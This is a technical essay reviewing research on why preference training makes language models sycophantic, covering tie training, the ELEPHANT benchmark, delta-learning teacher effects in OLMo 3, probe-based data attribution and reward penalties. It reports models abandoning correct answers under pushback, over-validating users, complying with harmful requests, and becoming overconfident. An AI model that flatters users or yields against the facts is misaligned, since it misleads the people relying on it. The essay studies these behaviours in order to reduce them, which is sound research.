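Training can pick up a bias even if every label is right. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain this by dividing the features of a response into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which don't. They study a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. As long as the differences in score stay small, DPO changes the weights by approximately

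w = (2/β) Σ^(−1) μ.

Here μ is the average difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses, Σ is a matrix of the average products of those differences, and β is the strength of DPO's KL penalty.

A spurious feature such as agreeableness can gain weight in two ways. The simpler is mean bias, where chosen responses are on average more agreeable than rejected ones, so the first training step raises the weight on agreeableness. The other is leakage, where differences in agreeableness correlate with differences in quality.

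Agreeableness can leak into the learned reward even when chosen and rejected responses are equally agreeable on average. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen response is 2 points better and 1 point more agreeable, and in the other half it is 1 point better and 1 point less agreeable. The labels record which response won but not by how much, so training approximately tries to give every chosen response the same lead. It can do this by weighting quality at 2 and agreeableness at −1, since 2 × 2 − 1 and 2 × 1 + 1 both equal 3. The model then penalizes agreeableness, and with other correlations it could learn to reward it. Curators therefore can't rely on balancing the averages alone, a limitation that *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges in its own method.

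Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the formula depends only on averages. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of those averages but doesn't change them. Moya and colleagues checked this by testing a small neural network on data in which the spurious correlations were reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

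### Tie training

Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. They pick the winner of each tie at random, then use DPO to train on the ties and ordinary pairs together. When ties made up a quarter of the neural network's data, accuracy on the reversed test rose to about 70%.

Random labels might seem to teach nothing, but they penalise any strong preference. Let m be the margin, meaning how much more DPO's implicit reward favours one response than the other. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

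ℓ(m) = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This loss is lowest at m = 0, because increasing the model's confidence raises the loss more when the label disagrees than it lowers the loss when the label agrees. The gradient with respect to the spurious weights is (β/2) tanh(m/2) d, where d is the difference between the responses' spurious features. The correction is zero at a margin of 0, 5% of its maximum strength at a margin of 0.1, and 76% at a margin of 2. The causal weights receive no direct gradient because the two responses are equally good.

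The theory also bounds the remaining spurious weight. Suppose a quarter of the data consists of ties, and the squared differences in spurious features are on average five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs. If those features also vary evenly and independently, the spurious weight shrinks to at most 37.5% of its former size.

Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, but irrelevant details such as lobby size almost always pointed to the same choice. Ordinary DPO reached 92% accuracy on data similar to the training set but only 64% when the irrelevant details pointed to the other hotel. Adding tied pairs of hotels with strongly contrasting irrelevant details raised the 64% to 87% and left the 92% unchanged.

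DPO measures the margin relative to the starting model, so ties counteract only preferences that DPO itself introduces. If supervised fine-tuning has already made the model flatter users, the margin still starts at zero and ties do not reduce the flattery. This limitation matters because Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began.

Ties about factual claims are also hard to build, because endorsing a user's false statement and correcting it are not equally good responses. A curator can pair two equally accurate answers, one plain and one full of compliments, but that targets flattery. Teaching a model when to agree takes pairs with a right answer, such as Pandey's. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the method's developers, acknowledges that pairs aimed at a known bias reduce it more per example, but argues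 that ties have the advantage of also weakening biases nobody has thought to look for.

Some ties are more useful than others, since a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then calculates how much each candidate tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. A rule that takes less compute picks the ties with the largest margins, which requires only running the trained model and the starting model on each response. Under a statistical assumption about the ties, this is the best rule that uses margins alone.

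On the hotel task with the irrelevant details reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. In a second task, where the misleading feature was the number of emojis in a response, accuracy was 68.4% with ties chosen by margin and 59.3% with ties chosen at random.

The researchers built these ties by changing only irrelevant details, so they could be confident that the responses were equally good. In ordinary preference data, a large margin might mean that one response really is better. Selecting by margin would then favour the pairs least suited to being ties, and random labels would weaken a preference the model ought to keep. The main experiments on both versions of tie training used synthetic data about hotels and emojis. The researchers give sycophancy as one of their motivations, but they did not test whether tie training reduces it.

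### Personal advice

Someone describing a quarrel with a partner often wants to know who was right, and no answer key can settle that. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) study what they call social sycophancy, or protecting a user's self-image too much. Their benchmark covers validating the user's feelings, giving vague advice, accepting the user's framing of a situation, and siding with the user in a conflict whichever side they are on.

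The ELEPHANT benchmark draws on four datasets: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users judged to be in the wrong, 3,777 statements that rest on unsupported assumptions, and 1,591 conflicts told from both sides. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the 11 models tested told each side that it was not at fault.

Some sycophantic behaviours are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Across three datasets of advice queries, 38% of preferred responses validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% gave vague advice, compared with 54%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

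Cheng and colleagues used human replies, rather than correct answers, to decide which model responses to prefer. For each prompt, they paired a response that validated the user with one that didn't, and preferred the one that matched the human reply. They built similar pairs for vagueness and framing, but for statements with unsupported assumptions they always preferred the response that challenged the user. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each set of pairs separately and on all of them together.

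The table shows how far the model's rate of each behaviour was above or below the human rate, in percentage points. The last column uses a fixed rate of 50% instead of the human rate, because its dataset has no human replies. The figures for the trained models come from held-out prompts.

| Pairs used for DPO | Validation, advice requests | Vagueness, advice requests | Framing, advice requests | Framing, unsupported assumptions |
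|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +59 | +73 | +30 | +32 |
| Validation | −12 | +36 | +27 | +11 |
| Vagueness | +6 | −4 | +18 | +29 |
| Framing | +53 | +67 | +32 | +35 |
| All | +38 | +11 | +19 | −15 |

The validation pairs and the vagueness pairs each worked well on the behaviour they targeted and also reduced others. The framing pairs had almost no effect, even on framing. Training on all the pairs together left much more validation than training on the validation pairs alone. When asked for a one-word verdict on both sides of a conflict, the model trained on the vagueness pairs cleared both parties 75% of the time, up from 68% before training. The other three trained models usually failed to give a verdict in the required form.

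These pairs still depend on a human reply to show whether validation was appropriate. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces that reply with the simulated reactions of other people affected by the user's behaviour. In one example, a busy researcher asks whether it would be fine to have an AI write their conference reviews. A frozen copy of the model lists people with a stake in this and keeps three: the papers' authors, the area chair who oversees the reviews, and the researcher's partner.

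The model being trained then writes ten responses. Some answer the request directly, some take a stakeholder's point of view, and some answer a version of the request retold from another person's perspective. Without this variety, a model that sides with users by default might produce no critical responses to choose from. The frozen copy decides whether the user and each stakeholder would veto each response. Each training pair consists of a chosen response that nobody vetoes and a rejected response with at least one veto. Training uses a variant of DPO that also directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

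Averaged over four models, the gap between how often the models and people endorsed a user's actions fell from 17.8 to 8.0 points on general advice. When users said they intended to cause harm, the endorsement rate fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. The models cleared 34.1% of Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, down from 75.0%. They cleared both sides in 26.6% of conflicts, down from 62.9%. The pairs built with Qwen3-8B also reduced sycophancy in the larger Qwen3-32B.

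The endorsement rate excludes responses that take no explicit position, and most responses to general advice questions take none. Qwen3-8B took a position in 11.5% of its responses to these questions before training and 28.2% afterwards. Training a model to stay neutral was not a good alternative. When users described harmful plans or actions, the neutral model almost never took a position, but it accepted their framing and validated their feelings more often than the model trained on stakeholder vetoes. For example, it told a user who admitted cheating on his girlfriend that his feelings were valid.

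The stakeholder method also made Qwen3-8B more likely to blame Reddit users whom others had judged not to be at fault, though its verdicts were more accurate overall. On conflicts told from both sides, the model blamed both parties about as often as it cleared both. The method still relies on some human judgment, because the researchers tuned its prompts and settings to match people's endorsement rate on a separate set of advice questions. They also trained a separate model for each dataset, so the results don't show that one set of pairs would work for all four kinds of request.

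## Why clean comparisons can still produce a sycophantic model

Filtering, relabelling and adding examples all work on the content of individual preference pairs. These methods work poorly when training on a dataset makes a model more sycophantic even though almost none of the pairs reward sycophancy. Camila Blank and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia describe such a case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

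### A rise with no visible source

The researchers studied OLMo 3 7B, an open language model whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. The stages after pretraining are SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. They asked each copy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, and used only questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. A simulated user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again."

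The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time when challenged. The rate rose to 31.6% after DPO and stayed about the same after RLVR. After DPO, it ranged from 0% to 92% depending on how the challenge was worded, and it had risen for ten of the 11 wordings.

The DPO dataset contains about 260,000 pairs, only 4% of them multi-turn conversations. A keyword search and an automated rater found 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and none of them rewarded sycophancy. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge every pair without showing it which response had been chosen. In 3,761 pairs, exactly one response endorsed a false claim by the user, and that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. When exactly one response endorsed a true claim, it was chosen 87.3% of the time. The labels therefore rewarded warranted agreement and penalized sycophancy.

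In Shapira and colleagues' idealized analysis, data like this should make a model less sycophantic, because the pooled log-odds of the agreeing response winning are ln(0.106/0.894), or about −2.1. But their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons for every prompt, and this dataset has almost no conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer. The model's behaviour in such conversations therefore depended on how it generalised from other prompts.

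### Learning the difference between two teachers

Nearly half of the pairs come from a method called delta learning. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The method assumes that the larger model's response is better, so nobody compares the two. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 21.1%. DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone gave 35% in the paper's main text, or 38.1% in its detailed results.

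A short calculation shows what DPO can learn from delta-learning pairs. Suppose a pair contains responses A and B, one from each teacher. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chosen teacher wrote A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)).

Here p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers would write response y. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so r is the reward that best fits the labels. Any trait more common in the chosen teacher's responses than in the rejected teacher's earns reward, whether or not it improves them.

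Blank and colleagues approximated this reward for sycophancy as ln(s_C/s_R), the log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates. Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B (13.6% against 0.6%), which gives a log-ratio of about 3.1. The researchers then generated new responses with nine teachers from three model families and trained 15 more students (the models that learn from these pairs). The log-ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76).

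Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the original delta-learning pairs reduced the student's rate from 35% to 0.6%. This isn't a usable remedy, because it trained the student to prefer a much weaker model's responses. The student's MMLU accuracy was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the student trained with the original labels, although part of the drop came from answers that ran past the length limit.

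The student trained on the original labels was far more sycophantic than either teacher. Imitating Qwen3-32B could not easily explain this, but DPO pushes a model in the direction of the difference between the teachers and can carry it past both. Consistent with this, SFT on only the chosen responses of the full dataset raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses gave rates of 32% to 45%.

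The larger teacher was usually also the more sycophantic one, so some other difference between large and small models might explain part of the correlation. Two comparisons in the detailed results help to separate size from sycophancy, and they disagree:

- OLMo 2 7B is more sycophantic than OLMo 2 32B (46.4% against 27.1%). Preferring the smaller model's responses gave a student rate of 17.9%, and preferring the larger model's gave 11.9%, as the teacher account predicts.
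- Qwen3-4B is slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B (6.7% against 5.3%). Preferring the smaller model's responses gave 6.6%, and preferring the larger model's gave 24.5%, which is the opposite of the prediction.

The teachers' measured rates are therefore a useful predictor but probably not the whole explanation.

An experiment with another open model, Tülu 3 8B, gives clearer evidence that the choice of teachers matters. Its original preference data came from a pool of models, with GPT as the judge, and DPO on that data lowered its sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. DPO on the new data raised the rate to 27.0%.

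### Why filtering failed

To look for the pairs responsible, they used a method that Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri introduced in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The method has four steps:

1. Collect prompts to which the model responds differently before and after DPO.
2. Run both responses to each prompt through the SFT model and average its internal activations over each response. Subtract the average for the earlier response from the average for the later one. The mean of these differences over all the prompts is the probe, a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
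3. Do the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected response's average activations from the chosen response's.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their direction matches the probe, remove the top-ranked pairs and repeat DPO.

Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking method on OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs cut this behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in compute, versus $320 for a method related to influence functions. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so a person reading these pairs could have spotted the problem.

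On OLMo 3, removing as many as 60,000 pairs barely changed sycophancy, probably because the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. DPO on a random 10,000 delta-learning pairs raised the sycophancy rate only to 14.3%, but 75,000 pairs raised it to 31.1%, about the same as the full dataset. A curator could therefore delete 70% of the data without much reducing sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues also tried to concentrate the signal by selecting the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. Students trained on these pairs were at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random ones, but the same method worked on an older collection that includes hh-rlhf. Pair-by-pair curation may therefore still suit datasets in which someone judged each response, even though it fails when the label depends only on which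 model wrote the response.

### Changing what DPO can learn

In a follow-up from Goodfire, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem and looked for solutions. They found that an AI judge labelled fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and that the sycophantic response was more often the rejected one. They built a better probe, but removing the 30,000 pairs it ranked highest reduced sycophancy only slightly.

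They also tried adjusting the reward for each example and inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the model doesn't learn to show it unprompted. Like filtering, these methods reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of what DPO was supposed to teach. Lowering the learning rate did about as well.

What worked was a penalty inside the training objective:

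L = L_DPO + λ · E[ν²].

L_DPO is the ordinary DPO loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ν estimates how much the model's preference for the chosen response depends on a sycophancy direction in its activations. The most successful version of ν multiplies how strongly that direction is present by how sensitive the preference is to it. The model can still represent sycophancy, but using it to tell chosen responses from rejected ones increases the loss.

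With this penalty, OLMo 3 7B kept roughly the sycophancy rate it had after SFT while retaining DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The penalty also worked on 13B and 32B models, with λ between 0.1 and 1. The preference pairs stayed the same throughout. The method requires a good sycophancy direction, and two other ways of calculating ν failed. Fel and colleagues used the same kind of test as Blank and colleagues, so their result does not show whether the penalty also reduces flattery or uncritical personal advice.

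### How much sycophancy is there before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. The paper tests three open models at every stage of training on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user argues against it. The second benchmark measures how often a model adopts a user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, and ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy. The table gives each score in percent after SFT and after preference training.

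| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

In every case, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase came from RLVR, which added 11.7 points to OLMo 3's opinion score.

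The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much of Tülu 3's eventual sycophancy was already present after SFT. On the opinion benchmark, a neutral model would side with users half the time, so sycophancy is the part of the score above 50%. By that measure, the share was still 83%.

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data against a sycophancy direction in each final model. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. This evidence is weaker than the benchmark results. The top datasets were full of words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the score may partly measure warmth. In OLMo 3, strengthening the direction hardly changed how sycophantic the model's open-ended answers were. The example counts also don't account for the finding that contrasting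 two responses taught more sycophancy than imitating the chosen one.

SFT data may carry the effects of earlier preference training, because developers often generate it with models that have already had such training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies tested whether OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 abandon correct answers. Blank and colleagues ran a second set of challenges in which the user named a wrong option, which makes the results easier to compare. The figures are again percentages after SFT and after DPO.

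| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| User disputes the answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5 → 31.6 | 11.4 → 7.0 |
| User names a wrong option (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5 → 96.7 | 71.4 → 61.2 |
| SycEval (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |

On the main test in each study, DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 less sycophantic. OLMo 3's increase was 19 points in one study and only 3 in the other, which used SycEval. The strength of the pressure probably explains much of this gap. SycEval's rebuttals escalate from a simple objection to appeals to authority, arguments and citations. The SFT model already gave way often under that kind of pressure, and almost always when a user named a wrong option, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. Mild challenges left much more room. The questions also differed, since Blank and colleagues used only ones that every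 model could answer.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. OLMo 3 usually yielded to a determined user by the end of SFT, and DPO made it yield to weaker objections as well. A developer who measured only one level of pressure could easily conclude that preference data was the main cause, or that it hardly mattered, depending on the level.

### When correcting one bias shifts another

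Removing one bias from the reward can increase another in the model's responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in a response. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left both confidence and accuracy unchanged.

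The length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users. But the training experiment did not test personal advice, where a length penalty could favour endorsing the user. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault, responses that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't.

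Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can reliably show whether a correction to the reward has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, because the outcome also depends on which responses the language model produces once it optimizes the corrected reward. They recommend training a model or running best-of-N with the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and the reported information was not enough to rule out that the bias had moved in any of them.

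### Remedies that do not require finding bad pairs

Developers who generate preference data with models can first measure how sycophantic those teacher models are. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or drawing responses from a large pool and having a judge pick the winners. Matching the rates does not guarantee success, as the students of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B show. A mixed pool helps but may not be enough, since the GPT-judged half of OLMo 3's data still raised sycophancy by almost 9 points. A judge tends to pick responses from more capable models, which are often more sycophantic.

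Developers could also drop particular teachers from the pool. In OLMo 2, removing every pair that involved any of four of the 20 teachers cut harmful compliance by 84%, more than removing the highest-ranked pairs did. Blank and colleagues did not report a similar test for sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, by curating the data for pretraining and SFT, but they did not retrain a model to test this. One way to start earlier is to use synthetic examples for SFT, as Wei and colleagues did.

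Another option is to subtract an agreement penalty from the reward. The smallest one that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues derived it, is

λ* = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and a penalty of λ multiplies them by exp(−βλ). The smallest sufficient penalty makes these two factors cancel out. If RLHF already makes corrections more likely, no penalty is necessary.

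In the 60-in-100 example, m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β, so the penalty equals the reward gap of about 0.405 at any β. When rewards vary within a group, the penalty depends on β. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, while half of the agreeing responses have a reward of 1 and half have −1. The average reward gap is zero, but the penalty must be 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.83 at β = 4. It grows because stronger optimization puts more weight on the highest-scoring agreeing responses.

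This penalty produces a model that agrees with false claims no more often than the base model does and, among all such models, is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the reward teaches. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that state a false belief. This version holds the average rate of agreement steady, but the rate on individual prompts can still change. Removing sycophancy that the base model already has would take a larger penalty than either version.

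A reliable detector of sycophantic agreement is hard to build, because users often imply beliefs without stating them, and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. Training may also teach the model forms of agreement that the detector misses.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a penalty of this kind. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's activations, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Using this corrected reward to choose the best of N sampled responses made several open models less sycophantic.

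In best-of-N sampling, a detector can penalize sycophantic responses that the model itself wrote. The OLMo 3 preference pairs contain hardly any such responses, which may be why adjusting the reward for each pair had little effect. With data like this, an agreement penalty would probably work only if it were applied to new responses that the model writes to users who are wrong or who dispute a correct answer.
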